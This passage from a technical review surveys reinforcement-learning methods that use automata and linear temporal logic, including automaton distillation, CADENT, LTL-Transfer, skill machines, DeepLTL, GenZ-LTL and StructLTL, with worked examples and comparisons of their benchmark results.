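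Static values ignore how long each event takes. Singireddy and colleagues illustrate this with a task that the agent can complete either by a and then b, or by c, then d, then e. It may not mix the two, so its first event commits it to one path. Suppose that finishing earns 1, γ is 0.9, b is 20 moves from a, and each of d and e is 3 moves from the event before it:

| First event | Events still to come | Static value | Moves still to come | Value to a trained teacher |
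|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.90 | 20 | 0.12 |
| c | 2 | 0.81 | 6 | 0.53 |

The static values favour a because its path has fewer events. A teacher trained in this world would favour c by a wide margin, and its averages would transfer that preference to the student.

The Diamond Mine task has this problem by design. The agent can finish by bringing home either one diamond or ten pieces of gold. To mine the diamond it needs a pickaxe, which takes wood and 30 pieces of iron. Once it has started on one option, it cannot switch to the other. The automaton has a separate state change for every piece of gold but does not track iron. The diamond path is therefore three events long (wood, diamond, home) and the gold path eleven, even though collecting the iron takes a long time. If only the final reward of 100 is counted and γ = 0.9, the static value of taking wood is 81 and that of taking the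 first piece of gold is about 35.

Loops in the automaton can make its plan differ more from what the agent must do in the environment. In Blind Craftsman, the agent has to make three tools and go home. Each tool uses one piece of wood and the agent can carry only two, so it has to go back and forth between the wood and the factory. The automaton represents these trips as a loop and has only four states. Its formula requires a visit to the factory after collecting wood, and being at home with three tools at some point, but does not specify that tools are made of wood. A planner that can choose any label can therefore get from the start to "home with three tools" in a single event. As a result, static values barely distinguish some stages that are far apart in practice, whereas a teacher's values are lower when more steps remain.

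A designer could unroll the loop by adding states that count the trips, but would have to know the maximum number of trips in advance, and that maximum may differ between environments. Singireddy and colleagues keep the loop so that the same small automaton fits every environment. They warn that with loops, methods based on the automaton alone may train more slowly than an agent that doesn't use it.

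A teacher's values can also mislead the student. If b were close to a in the student's world and the other path were long, the averages in the table would at first steer the student the wrong way. Singireddy and colleagues therefore expect dynamic distillation to work when the best policies in the two environments pass through similar sequences of automaton states.

### Larger grids and a continuous world

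The teachers learned on random 7-by-7 grids and the students on separately generated 10-by-10 grids. Besides Diamond Mine and Blind Craftsman, the tasks included Dungeon Quest, where the agent needs a key to get a sword out of a chest, and then both the sword and a shield to defeat a dragon. Its automaton has 7 states, and the one for Diamond Mine has 15. Agents received a reward of 100 for completing a task, smaller rewards for items along the way and −0.1 per step. They trained for 2 million steps or until they converged.

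Singireddy and colleagues compared automaton distillation with CRM (which replays each step in every automaton state), Q-learning on the product process and plain Q-learning. Distillation learned faster than all three on each task, averaged over 20 trials. They report learning curves but no overall speed-up number.

Of these baselines, Q-learning on the product process is the best test of the imported values, and comparing dynamic with static distillation isolates the teacher's contribution. Plain Q-learning was a fairer baseline than in the coffee task because, according to the first version of *Automaton Distillation* (2023), the environment state included the agent's inventory, which records much of its progress. The CRM results do not directly test the argument about short paths, because that argument applies to values planned on the automaton and CRM without shaping does no such planning.

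In a harder variant of Blind Craftsman, only the student's map had rivers to walk around. The student with distilled values again converged faster, but the curve in the 2023 version shows a single trial.

The most ambitious test transferred the automaton from a grid to a continuous world. The student moved an agent around a square 7 cm wide and collected objects by coming within 0.4 cm of them. The student's states and actions had no counterpart in the teacher's grid, so it could not have copied a Q-table or imitated the teacher's moves. Automaton distillation still applies because both worlds have events such as "wood" and "factory". The student used TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions, with the teacher's averages mixed into its targets as before. It learned all three tasks substantially faster than TD3 from scratch. Singireddy and colleagues did not compare this student with one trained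 by static distillation, so the automaton alone might account for some of the gain.

The curves leave out the teacher's training, although a 7-by-7 grid is cheap to learn in.

### CADENT: adding action preferences and a gate

*CADENT* (Alinejad, Wang and Atia, 2026) adds the teacher's preferences among actions, because the averages don't indicate which action to take. It also replaces the fixed fading schedule with a gate that depends on how well the student predicts its own rewards.

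CADENT gives the student two kinds of guidance. When a step changes the automaton state from q to q′, the student receives a bonus proportional to the teacher's average Q-value for that change. On every step, it also receives a correction

g = λ · ( π_teacher(a | q) − π_student(a | s) ),

where λ sets the strength and the two terms are the probabilities that teacher and student would choose action a. The correction raises the value of actions that the teacher takes more often than the student does. The teacher's probabilities depend only on the automaton state, not on the agent's position. If the office was usually east of the coffee in the teacher's building, the student with coffee in hand will lean east wherever it is, which helps only if its own office lies that way.

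The gate uses the student's prediction error δ, the difference between the usual Q-learning target and the current estimate. For each state and action, the student keeps a running average V of the size of its errors and computes its trust in its own experience:

ω = 1 / (1 + exp(k(V − θ)))

Here θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply trust changes around it. The update to the Q-value is then the learning rate times

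ω · δ + (1 − ω) · (bonus + g).

With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, an average error of 0.8 gives a trust of about 0.05, so the student relies mostly on the teacher. An average error of 0.2 gives a trust of about 0.95, so it relies mostly on its own experience.

The student's errors can be small because it has not learned anything yet. CADENT starts with all Q-values and error averages at zero. In a task with no reward until the end, early steps produce no error, so V stays at zero and trust stays at 0.99 with these settings. The student then nearly ignores the teacher in places where it has learned nothing. Intermediate rewards or a per-step penalty would weaken this effect.

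The gate also does not meet the condition in the convergence theorem for automaton distillation, because the teacher's weight never quite reaches zero, and in a noisy environment the errors may stay large permanently. Alinejad and colleagues prove a bound on the size of each update, but bounded updates can still add up to a large error over many steps. They leave convergence as an open problem.

They tested CADENT in four domains, with five runs each:

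| Domain | Student's environment | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Blind Craftsman | 25-by-25 grid | long trips, repeated loops |
| Dungeon Quest | 20-by-20 grid | strict order of items |
| Mountain Car Collection | a weak rover on a slope, 9 state variables | building up momentum to climb |
| Warehouse Robotics | 10-by-12 layout, 12 state variables | a long sequence of jobs on limited battery |

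The warehouse teacher trained on a 6-by-8 layout with the stations in different places. The baselines were automaton distillation, policy distillation (which trains the student to match the teacher's action probabilities) and learning without transfer. This comparison's version of automaton distillation gave the student a bonus for progress in the automaton instead of mixing values into the student's targets, so it may perform differently from the original.

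Alinejad and colleagues report that CADENT needed 40 to 60 per cent fewer environment steps than the baselines to reach the same performance, but elsewhere that the baselines needed 40 to 60 per cent *more* steps, which would be a reduction of only 29 to 38 per cent. The individual results do not show which is right, because they are counted in episodes, which vary in length. In Blind Craftsman, CADENT was close to optimal by episode 600, while the agent without transfer took over 900, a reduction of at least a third. In Mountain Car Collection, CADENT reached the best path length by episode 400, against more than 700 for automaton distillation, a reduction of at least 43 per cent.

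CADENT's final policies were also better. In Dungeon Quest, CADENT settled at about 80 steps per episode, while policy distillation settled at more than 120. In the warehouse, policy distillation was unstable, which Alinejad and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between the two layouts.

Removing either the automaton bonus or the action preferences made the student learn more slowly in Blind Craftsman. With trust fixed at 0.5, the student learned quickly at first but ended with a worse policy, as one would expect if the teacher's influence never fades.

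CADENT keeps a separate Q-value and error average for each state-action pair, so the student has to revisit the same pairs often enough for the averages to be reliable. Alinejad and colleagues leave to future work an extension to deep function approximation, where a network would estimate these values for states the student has never visited.

### What teacher and student have to share

Both methods assume that the same automaton describes the task in both environments. If the new building has a locked office and the robot must fetch a key after the coffee, the automaton needs another state, and the teacher has no average for the transitions into or out of it. Unlike automaton distillation, CADENT also requires both agents to have the same actions.

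Each environment also needs its own event detector. The detectors can work differently: the grid's detector checks which tile the agent is on, while the continuous world's detector measures a distance. But they must report the same set of propositions accurately, because the student uses each label both to update its automaton state and to look up the teacher's value.

Someone usually has to write the automaton as well. In *Bidirectional End-to-End Framework for Transfer from Abstract Models in Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, Alinejad, Nwaorgu and colleagues (2025) instead infer it from recorded trajectories, which they also use to build a simplified environment for the teacher. They then use distillation to transfer the teacher's values to a student in the original environment. The student learned faster than standard algorithms did from scratch.

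## Tests on unseen specifications: recombining learned subpolicies

A robot that receives new instructions all day cannot retrain for each one, but it may be able to complete a task whose automaton it has never seen by running its old subpolicies in a new order. Prohibitions make this difficult, because a subpolicy that always reaches the axe may lead the agent over something the new task forbids. In *LTL-Transfer*, Liu, Shah and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that checks for such violations before the agent moves.

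### From one subpolicy per state to one per transition

The agent first learns its training tasks with LPOPL, which gives it one subpolicy per automaton state. Such a subpolicy can leave its state in several ways. If the agent needs wood and an axe in either order, for example, the same subpolicy leads to the axe from some cells and to the wood from others. Liu and colleagues therefore cut it into one subpolicy per transition. A program runs the original repeatedly from every cell of the map and counts which transitions follow. Each new subpolicy takes the same actions as the original, but has a record attached:

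- k, the condition that stays true while the subpolicy runs
- e, the event that ends it
- f(s), the fraction of runs from cell s that end with e

For a subpolicy trained on "eventually axe", k is "not axe" and e is "axe".

The program compiles a new formula into a reward machine and deletes every transition that no stored subpolicy can make safely. It then finds all remaining paths from the current machine state to the goal. The agent runs the subpolicy with the highest f at its current cell, choosing from those that match the first transition on one of these paths. If the machine state does not change, the agent discards that subpolicy and tries the next, giving up when none are left. The procedure always terminates, and if it reports success, the agent has satisfied the formula.

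### The wood and the axe

Liu and colleagues give two tests for whether a subpolicy matches a transition. Let "stay" be the condition under which the new machine remains in its current state, "go" the condition for the desired transition, and "fail" the condition for a transition to a state from which the agent can't complete the task. The expression sat(x) means that some label makes x true, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

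The strict test requires that every label allowed by k also satisfies "stay", and that every label allowed by e also satisfies "go":

¬sat(k ∧ ¬stay) ∧ ¬sat(e ∧ ¬go)

The relaxed test only requires some overlap, as long as no label allowed by k or e leads to failure and e always moves the machine out of its current state:

sat(k ∧ stay) ∧ sat(e ∧ go) ∧ ¬sat(k ∧ fail) ∧ ¬sat(e ∧ fail) ∧ ¬sat(e ∧ stay)

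Suppose the agent has learned "eventually axe" and "eventually wood" separately, and must now collect wood, but not before the axe. In the start state, "stay" is ¬axe ∧ ¬wood, and "fail" is wood ∧ ¬axe. The axe subpolicy has k = ¬axe, which allows a step onto wood. That step violates "stay" and satisfies "fail", so both tests reject the subpolicy. The program deletes the transition, which leaves no path to the goal, so the agent does not start. On the example map, running the two subpolicies in order would have taken the agent through the wood on its way to the axe. The relaxed test accepts the same subpolicy for the task "axe, then wood", where collecting wood early does no harm.

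The outcome is different if the training tasks included "(not wood) until axe", because the agent then learned to walk around the wood. The record for that subpolicy includes this restriction (k = ¬axe ∧ ¬wood), so the subpolicy passes the relaxed test for the new task and for other tasks that forbid wood until the agent has the axe.

The tests compare conditions and ignore actual routes, so the agent refuses even when its usual path to the axe is clear. They also check only the intended transition. Moves never failed in the grid experiments, but in an environment where they can, a slip could trigger another transition that neither test has checked.

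### Fifty training formulas and 500 new ones

Liu and colleagues tested the method on four Minecraft-like maps of 19 by 19 cells with nine types of object. Each task was a list of objects to visit, with up to three kinds of ordering rule. A "hard" order forbids visiting b before a. A "soft" order allows an early visit to b if the agent visits b again once it has reached a, and a "strictly soft" order requires that second visit to be at a later step than a. After training on 50 formulas with mixed rules, the agent attempted 100 new formulas in each of five sets: hard, soft, strictly soft, unordered and mixed.

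With the relaxed test, the agent completed over 90 per cent of the 500 new tasks without further training, and it never broke a rule irrecoverably. Its success rate was nearly perfect on the three of the five sets that contain no prohibitions. Even if it completed all 300 tasks in those sets, it must also have completed more than 150 of the 200 in the hard and mixed sets.

The agent succeeded less often under the strict test. In one example, an agent that had trained on five formulas had to visit a workbench, grass and an axe in any order. Crossing the grass on the way to the axe would be progress, but it would also change the machine state, so a subpolicy whose k allows it fails the strict test. The agent found no permitted path and did not attempt the task. With the relaxed test, it visited all three. On the mixed formulas, the agent failed the strict test mainly because it found no permitted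 path. Under the relaxed test, it more often started and then ran out of safe subpolicies.

LPOPL alone did worse than an agent that took 500 random steps, because it attempts only formulas that arose in training. LTL2Action, whose network takes the formula as input, was nearly perfect on the three sets without prohibitions, but on the others it irrecoverably violated specifications about as often as the random agent. However, it had trained on only the same 50 formulas, and such networks normally train on far more. The comparison therefore favours LTL-Transfer when training formulas are scarce, but gives little information about how LTL2Action would perform with more.

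The source and target tasks also shared a map. The values of f depend on the layout, so the program would have to repeat its runs from every cell for a new map. Liu and colleagues used a university cluster for the original runs.

They also tried the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in a mock household of 25 grid cells. In simulation, it learned to go to desk A but not before fetching a book, and to go to desk B but not before fetching juice. It then completed eight new tasks, covering every way to fetch the two items in turn and deliver each to one of the desks. As expected, it did not attempt two others. One required the order book, desk A, juice, desk B, with no early visits. The stored subpolicy for fetching the book guarantees only that the robot avoids desk A, so the robot might have reached the juice on its way to the book. Built-in software handled walking and arm movements,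 so the experiment mainly tested how the method chose and ordered subpolicies.

### Rules fixed in training and rules added later

Other methods learn subpolicies that do not depend on any particular automaton. *The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains one subpolicy (or "option") per subgoal, then plans over the automaton to choose among them. Training penalizes violations of safety rules, so a subpolicy that has learned to avoid obstacles keeps avoiding them in every new task, but it cannot follow a prohibition introduced later. Liu and colleagues point out that methods of this kind would break the wood-and-axe rule.

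Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022), in *Skill Machines*, make it possible to add some prohibitions after training. They use Boolean task algebra, a method for combining value functions with "and", "or" and "not". The agent learns Q(s, g, a), the value of action a in state s when it is aiming for goal g, with a penalty for ending at any other goal. The operations are:

- A or B: max(Q_A, Q_B)
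- A and B: min(Q_A, Q_B)
- not A: Q_max + Q_min − Q_A

Here Q_max is the value function when every goal earns the maximum reward, and Q_min the one when every goal earns the minimum.

The agent's state also records which "constraint" propositions have changed since the subpolicy began, so that the agent can handle prohibitions along the way. Reaching a button directly and reaching it through a blue region are then separate goals. Suppose the task is "button, without entering blue", and rewards are 1 or 0. The direct route scores 1 for "button" and 0 for "entered blue", so "not entered blue" scores 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the minimum of "button" and "not entered blue" is 1. The route through blue scores 1 for both "button" and "entered blue", so "not entered blue" scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the minimum is 0. The agent chooses the direct route, although it never trained on this combination.

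A skill machine assigns one such combination to each state of a reward machine. A planner finds the most valuable transition and marks transitions with zero value as ones to avoid. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the resulting policy completes the task if moves are deterministic and the agent can bring about every event in the automaton from any environment state. The second condition is demanding because it fails if the only way to the button leads through the blue region.

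In the office gridworld, the agent trained 11 basic skills for 100,000 steps and reused them in four experiments of 400,000 steps each, averaged over 60 runs. The skill machines were near-optimal from the start. With additional Q-learning, they reached their final performance faster than CRM and HRM, with or without reward shaping. On the longest task, which combined repeated deliveries with a patrol, CRM did not learn the task in the available time. In a game with image inputs, where the skills were only approximate, the skill machines were close to optimal on average. But on the two tasks with the hardest constraints, small errors sometimes added up to failure, so the guarantee does not extend to imperfectly learned skills.

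Combining skills is appealing because the number of possible conditions grows so quickly. With n propositions, there are 2^(2ⁿ) different Boolean conditions, which is 256 for three propositions and about 4.3 billion for five. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) argues that these combinations make generalisation difficult, more than the structure of the formula does. Its agent pursues only the next subgoal in the automaton and handled complex new formulas substantially better than earlier methods. The paper suggests Boolean task algebra as a possible improvement.

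*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026) recombines behaviour learned from demonstrations instead of rewards. One network proposes short sequences of actions, and another predicts which propositions will hold after the next change of label. Neither network receives a formula during training. At run time, the controller scores each proposal by the expected value of γᵈ, where d is the number of transitions left to reach an accepting automaton state after that change, and executes the proposal with the highest score.

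In a simple navigation world, each demonstration led to a single coloured region, but the controller completed sequences of up to five regions and three more complex formulas in all 50 runs of each. The best rival, which was designed to learn from formulas but had only single-goal data here, succeeded in 12 to 60 per cent of runs on the complex formulas. On a simulated robot arm trained on six hours of human play, the controller's success rate averaged 94.3 per cent over six composite tasks. A real arm, trained on 130 demonstrations of pouring from a box, alternated between two bowls for three full cycles in all five trials.

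New safety rules were much harder for the simulated arm. When it also had to avoid a region, hold its gripper at a set angle or keep the gripper open, success averaged 14 per cent. Adjusting the chosen actions to move them further from a violation raised success to 92.7 per cent. This adjustment requires a measurable margin, such as the distance to a forbidden region. A rule such as "the light must stay off" has no useful margin until the light is already on. The controller also looks only one label change ahead and, unlike LTL-Transfer, is not guaranteed to satisfy the formula.

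### How far the combined policy is from the best one

LTL-Transfer chooses subpolicies by their probability of success, regardless of route length. Skill machines optimise each stage separately. Both can therefore choose the nearer coffee station even when doing so makes the whole delivery longer.

Araki and colleagues reduce this problem by planning over the whole task. They proved that their plan is optimal under certain conditions, including that each subgoal is true in only one environment state. Planning for a new task took 10 to 50 iterations and required no new experience. A greedy agent that always chose the next subgoal that was easiest to reach needed no planning, but took longer routes on tasks with a choice of subgoals. On two simulated robot arms, the subgoals were regions instead of points, so this condition did not hold. QRM, which learns a separate subpolicy for each machine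 state, took about ten times as long to train on the arms as their method did, but eventually earned higher returns. Araki and colleagues suggest that QRM learned to swing through one subgoal towards the next.

*Planning with a Learned Policy Basis to Optimally Solve Complex Tasks* (Kuric, Infante and colleagues, 2024) removes the single-state condition. It treats each place where an event can happen, such as each coffee station, as a separate "exit". For every policy π, the agent learns successor features ψ, which measure how likely and how soon the policy reaches each exit. The value of a policy is w · ψ, where the weight w of an exit is the value of the rest of the task from there. In the earlier example, the near coffee station has a weight of 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 and the far one a weight of 0.9² = 0.81. This difference more than offsets the two extra steps to the far station, so the planner correctly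 chooses the far station.

The agent learns a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every possible weighting of the exits. For a new task, it only computes the weights by planning on the automaton. Kuric and colleagues prove that the result is optimal even when moves have random outcomes, if the policies in the set are optimal. In an office with two locations for each item, their agent found the optimal route on a task where logical options chose a longer one. It had to learn more policies, 12 for 6 exits in the office and 15 for 4 exits in a delivery world, but planning was faster because it considered only the exits, not every cell.

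The extra policies matter most in random environments. In one test, wind blows the agent up or down as it crosses a grid towards two equally good goals. The best policy heads straight ahead and commits to a goal as late as possible. Logical options include no such policy, since each option aims for one goal from the start. Logical options averaged a reward of −22.7, against −19.7 for the agent of Kuric and colleagues.

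Covering every such compromise can require very many policies. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that in some random environments, each non-empty set of acceptable goals has a different best action. With 16 goals, there are 65,535 such sets. In a deterministic environment, Boolean task algebra needs only two value functions, Q_max and Q_min, however many goals there are. To build the value function for a new task, the agent copies the values for acceptable goals from Q_max and the rest from Q_min.

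Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also tested this shortcut in a 16-room gridworld where the agent could slip and move in the wrong direction, with a probability of up to 0.5. The combined policies performed close to optimally when slips were rare, but fell further below optimal as slips became more common. The original form of Boolean task algebra, which needs six value functions for 16 goals, lost more performance.

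## Tests on unseen specifications: one network that reads the formula or automaton

An agent can learn a single policy that takes a description of the task as input, instead of storing a subpolicy for each transition as LTL-Transfer does. In every training episode, the agent receives a new random specification, with a reward of 1 for satisfying it and usually −1 for breaking it. A program tracks what remains to be done and gives the network an encoding of it at each step. If the network learns how the parts of the encoding relate to behaviour, it can follow a formula it has never seen, with no further training. The methods differ mainly in the encoding.

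Most of the tests use two environments from Vaezipoor and colleagues' LTL2Action experiments. LetterWorld is a 7-by-7 grid in which 12 letters appear twice each, and the agent has 75 steps to visit letters as the formula requires. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot with continuous steering and acceleration drives among coloured circles for up to 1,000 steps. It senses the circles by lidar. Both environments place the letters or circles at random in each episode, so the policy cannot memorise a map.

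### A network over the formula

LTL2Action encodes the formula that progression leaves after each step. A formula is a tree. For example, "(not lava) until egg" has "until" at the root, "not" and "egg" below it, and "lava" below "not". A graph neural network gives each node a vector and repeatedly updates it using the vectors of the nodes beneath. After several rounds, the root's vector summarises the whole formula. The policy network receives this vector along with the observation.

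Because the remaining formula records the agent's progress, the policy needs no memory of its own. Vaezipoor and colleagues found that, on tasks with prohibitions, a recurrent encoder averaged a reward of 0.89 with progression and 0.32 without it. The agent without progression had a memory and could in principle have tracked its own progress. This is one of the clearest tests among these experiments of what visible stages contribute, because both agents were given the task.

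The training formulas with prohibitions had up to three stages in sequence and up to two sequences to complete in parallel, which allows over 970 million tasks. With six stages, the graph network still averaged a reward of 0.99. With three parallel sequences, it averaged only 0.64. Since a violation gives a reward of −1, the network may have succeeded on 64 per cent of tasks with no violations, or on up to 82 per cent with violations on the other 18 per cent. Tasks without prohibitions were much easier. Tripling either their stages or their parallel sequences left the average reward at 0.98 or higher.

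The encoder can also learn before the agent enters the environment. In a toy world with no space or movement, the agent chooses one proposition to make true at each step, so finishing quickly depends only on interpreting the formula correctly. This pretraining sped up learning in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, and later work on automata adopted it.

### Encoding a finite automaton

The formulas "a and b" and "b and a" mean the same thing but have different syntax trees, so a formula encoder has to learn that they are equivalent. Minimising an automaton removes such differences. *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024) therefore applies a graph network to the automaton. When a task has several requirements, each keeps its own automaton, and an "and" node joins them. With five automata of ten states each,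 the network reads 50 states, whereas a single combined automaton could have 100,000.

It is not obvious how to draw random automata for training. The researchers observe that every path through an automaton is a series of "reach this and avoid that" problems. They generate such a series, redirect some of its transitions at random and minimise the resulting automaton. They pretrain the encoder on these "reach-avoid derived" (RAD) automata in a toy world like that of LTL2Action, then usually freeze it while the policy learns.

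Without pretraining, the policies barely learned the tasks. With a pretrained, frozen encoder, they satisfied over 95 per cent of sampled RAD tasks in LetterWorld. Another policy trained only on single-stage tasks, with several to complete at once, but satisfied 90 per cent of tasks from the full RAD distribution. Its ability to handle successive stages must have come largely from the encoder, which was pretrained on longer automata.

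Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, ask when reading a vector is as good as reading the automaton itself. They define a distance between two automata A and B:

d(A, B) = max over labels σ of [ |r(A, σ) − r(B, σ)| + γ · d(A′, B′) ]

Here r is the reward for reading label σ, and A′ and B′ are what remains of each automaton afterwards. The distance is zero exactly when the two tasks have equal remainders, as defined earlier. The encoder learns vectors whose distances match d. If it has enough capacity and training reaches the optimum, different tasks get different vectors, and a policy that reads the vectors can be optimal for every task in the set. Training used automata with at most 10 states, but in tests no two different sampled tasks shared a vector, even for automata with 11 to 20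 states. The new vectors also improved policy learning over those from 2024.

This guarantee does not explain success on unseen tasks. Numbering the tasks would also distinguish them, yet Azran and colleagues found that arbitrary identifiers made transfer worse. The paper's other theorem, which has a similar limit, shows that a policy for a finite set of automata is PAC-learnable with discounted rewards, using a number of samples polynomial in the number of environment states times the number of automata. With four labels, three ordinary states, one accepting state and one rejecting state, there are 5¹² ≈ 244 million possible transition tables, though many describe the same task. An agent that generalises well needs far less experience than a bound of this kind allows, and the evidence that networks generalise this well is experimental.

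### Sequences of subgoals and endless tasks

A third approach breaks the specification into sequences of subgoals before the network sees it. In *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options*, Xu and Fekri (2022) train a subpolicy for each proposition and give it the list of later subgoals. With this list, a subpolicy for collecting wood can learn to skip the nearest wood if it lies in the wrong direction for the later subgoals.

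In two gridworlds and a robot navigation task, the agent learned much faster than agents that read the whole formula. A version that ignored later subgoals learned quickly at first but ended with the worst results. Hindsight replay contributed more than the special value function for long sequences.

These methods stop when the task is complete, so they cannot handle tasks such as "keep visiting blue and green forever". A Büchi automaton can represent such tasks. It reads an infinite sequence of labels and accepts it if the run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. For the blue-and-green task, the automaton can wait for blue, then for green, then enter an accepting state and start again, so it accepts exactly the sequences with infinitely many completed rounds. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) uses a variant in which the agent can choose to jump between certain automaton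 states without moving. For "eventually stay on green forever", the agent jumps when it is ready to begin its final stay, and leaving green after that counts as failure.

DeepLTL searches the automaton for every path from the current state to a cycle that contains an accepting state. Each path becomes a sequence of pairs, each giving the labels to reach next and the labels to avoid until then. For "(not blue) until (green and eventually yellow)", the first pair is "reach green, avoid blue" and the second is "reach yellow, avoid nothing". The policy trains on random sequences of these pairs, not on formulas, and a curriculum gradually makes the sequences longer. For a new formula, a learned value function scores each path and the agent follows the highest-scoring one. So if the task is "green or yellow, but never blue" and green lies behind blue, the agent can head for yellow.

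Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL on 16 formulas in LetterWorld, ZoneEnv and FlatWorld, a continuous map where regions can overlap. Its success rates ranged from 86 to 100 per cent. On the five LetterWorld formulas, DeepLTL averaged 7 to 12 steps, while GCRL-LTL, which chains together policies for single propositions, averaged 10 to 26. On one endless LetterWorld task, DeepLTL completed about 18 rounds per episode and GCRL-LTL about 7.

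### Large automata and combinations of propositions

Listing every path becomes impractical for large automata. SemLTL, the method of *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, avoids this by building only the states the agent visits. It labels each state with the formula that remains to be satisfied. A recurring goal such as "always eventually red" never changes under progression, so a second formula, "eventually red", tracks the current round and resets each time the agent completes that round.

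The network reads numbers computed from these formulas, including "trueness", the share of truth assignments that satisfy the formula when each temporal part is treated as a separate yes-or-no variable. "Eventually red, and eventually always yellow" has two such parts, both of which must be true, so its trueness is 1/4. Once red has occurred, only the second part remains and trueness rises to 1/2, which indicates to the network that red is useful now. The measure is crude because "eventually red, and always not red" also scores 1/4, although no agent can satisfy it.

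Another set of numbers is an estimate of which propositions will matter after the next one. To test these, the researchers built a world with two rooms, each reached by a one-way conveyor belt. Both rooms contain a parcel, but one also has a hammer and the other a wrench. An agent told only its next step, to fetch a parcel, has to guess which room has the tool it will need later, so it succeeds half the time. SemLTL quickly found the optimal policy, but without these numbers its success rate stayed at 50 per cent.

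In LetterWorld, one family of test formulas had automata with 1,072 states on average. SemLTL built about seven of those states per episode and succeeded 91 per cent of the time, while LTL2Action succeeded 12 per cent of the time. DeepLTL could not choose its first action within ten minutes. It also timed out on endless tasks whose automata averaged only 38 states, because even a small automaton can contain a very large number of paths. On smaller finite tasks, DeepLTL did as well as SemLTL or slightly better.

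Another problem arises when propositions can be true in any combination. With four propositions, DeepLTL may have to represent "a and not c" as a list of four separate labels: a alone, a with b, a with d, and a with both. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) converts each such list into the shortest equivalent Boolean formula. Its network, StructLTL, builds a vector for the formula from the vectors of its propositions, so what it learned about a and b separately can help when "a and b" first appears. An attention mechanism then adjusts the current subgoal's vector to account for later subgoals, giving less weight to those further away.

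### Whether the policy should look ahead

DeepLTL and StructLTL give the policy the whole sequence of subgoals, while GenZ-LTL, the method from *One Subgoal at a Time*, gives it only the next one.

The earlier office with two coffee stations shows what this loses. An agent that sees only "coffee" goes to the near station and needs 12 steps for the delivery, while one that also sees "then office" can learn the 7-step route. Both complete the task if there is enough time, but the first fails if the episode lasts only 10 steps or if the door of the near coffee room locks behind it.

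A policy that sees one stage at a time has far fewer inputs to learn than one that reads whole chains of stages. Suppose there are eight places and each stage has the form "reach one place and avoid one other". There are 56 such stages, so a policy that sees them one at a time can practise them all. There are almost 10 million chains of four stages, so a policy that reads whole chains can practise only a small fraction of them, and it may have to follow chains longer than any in training.

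*One Subgoal at a Time* combines this with two other changes. First, its method, GenZ-LTL, learns a separate estimate of the worst violation ahead and treats avoidance as a constraint that comes before reward. A penalty of −1 would let the agent trade safety for speed. With γ = 0.9, a 4-step route with a 10 per cent chance of a violation on the last step is worth 0.8 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.58, more than a safe 8-step route at 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. Second, observation reduction replaces the separate sensor readings for each colour with two, one for whatever the agent should reach and one for the nearest thing to avoid. "Reach green, avoid blue" and "reach yellow, avoid red" are then the same task to the network. This works only if the agent senses every proposition in the same way.

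GenZ-LTL succeeded in 98 per cent of runs on four hard ZoneEnv formulas, compared with 87 per cent for DeepLTL and 70 per cent for the RAD embeddings. Its safety advantage was clearest on endless tasks, in episodes ten times as long as those in training. On two ZoneEnv tasks with a permanent prohibition, it broke the rule in 7 and 3 per cent of runs, while DeepLTL did so in 39 and 38 per cent. If GenZ-LTL's agent takes too long over a subgoal, it switches to another that would also make progress. According to the paper, this greedy procedure can still miss an existing solution.

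Standard ZoneEnv hardly penalises greed, because reaching one circle never makes another unreachable. Jackermeier and colleagues changed that by making all green zones disappear once the robot enters a purple one. They also built a warehouse where the robot carries crates and vases between regions, so that several propositions can be true at once. These are average success rates over ten training runs per method:

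| Test | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL without observation reduction | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified ZoneEnv, five ordinary tasks | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Modified ZoneEnv, three tasks that require looking ahead | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Warehouse, five tasks with complex combinations | 0.60 | 0.61 | not applicable | 0.92 |
| Warehouse, six tasks with three-way combinations after training on two-way ones | 0.41 | 0.63 | not applicable | 0.92 |

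Without observation reduction, GenZ-LTL did no better than DeepLTL on the ordinary tasks, so its lead there seems to come from the simpler observations, not from ignoring later subgoals. On the tasks that require looking ahead, it failed almost half the time with or without the reduction.

The warehouse results support the claim in *One Subgoal at a Time* that combinations of propositions are a major source of difficulty. On unseen three-way combinations, GenZ-LTL, which sees one subgoal at a time, beat DeepLTL, which sees long sequences. But StructLTL did much better than either while still looking ahead, so a policy can handle new combinations without ignoring later subgoals. GenZ-LTL still had shorter successful runs than StructLTL on all eight ZoneEnv tasks, where its reduced observations apply (for example, 179 steps against 222 on the first task).

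In *SpecMAGIC* (2026), a central planner looks ahead and works out a sequence of reach-avoid subtasks for a team of agents. Each agent's policy receives only its current subtask. The teams generalised well to varied finite- and infinite-horizon specifications, but the central planner may become a bottleneck as the number of agents grows.

### Results on longer and harder formulas

The table gives each method's results on some of the hardest tests in its own paper. "Violations" are runs that broke the specification, not runs that ran out of time.

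| Method | Environments | Training tasks | Main baselines | Harder test | Success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | LetterWorld, ZoneEnv | random formulas, up to 3 stages with prohibitions | no formula; no progression; next proposition only | 6 stages with prohibitions | about 0.99 | under 0.01 |
| RAD embeddings | LetterWorld, ZoneEnv | random automata, up to 10 states each | no pretraining; LTL2Action | reach-avoid chains of up to 10 symbols | over 0.90 | not given |
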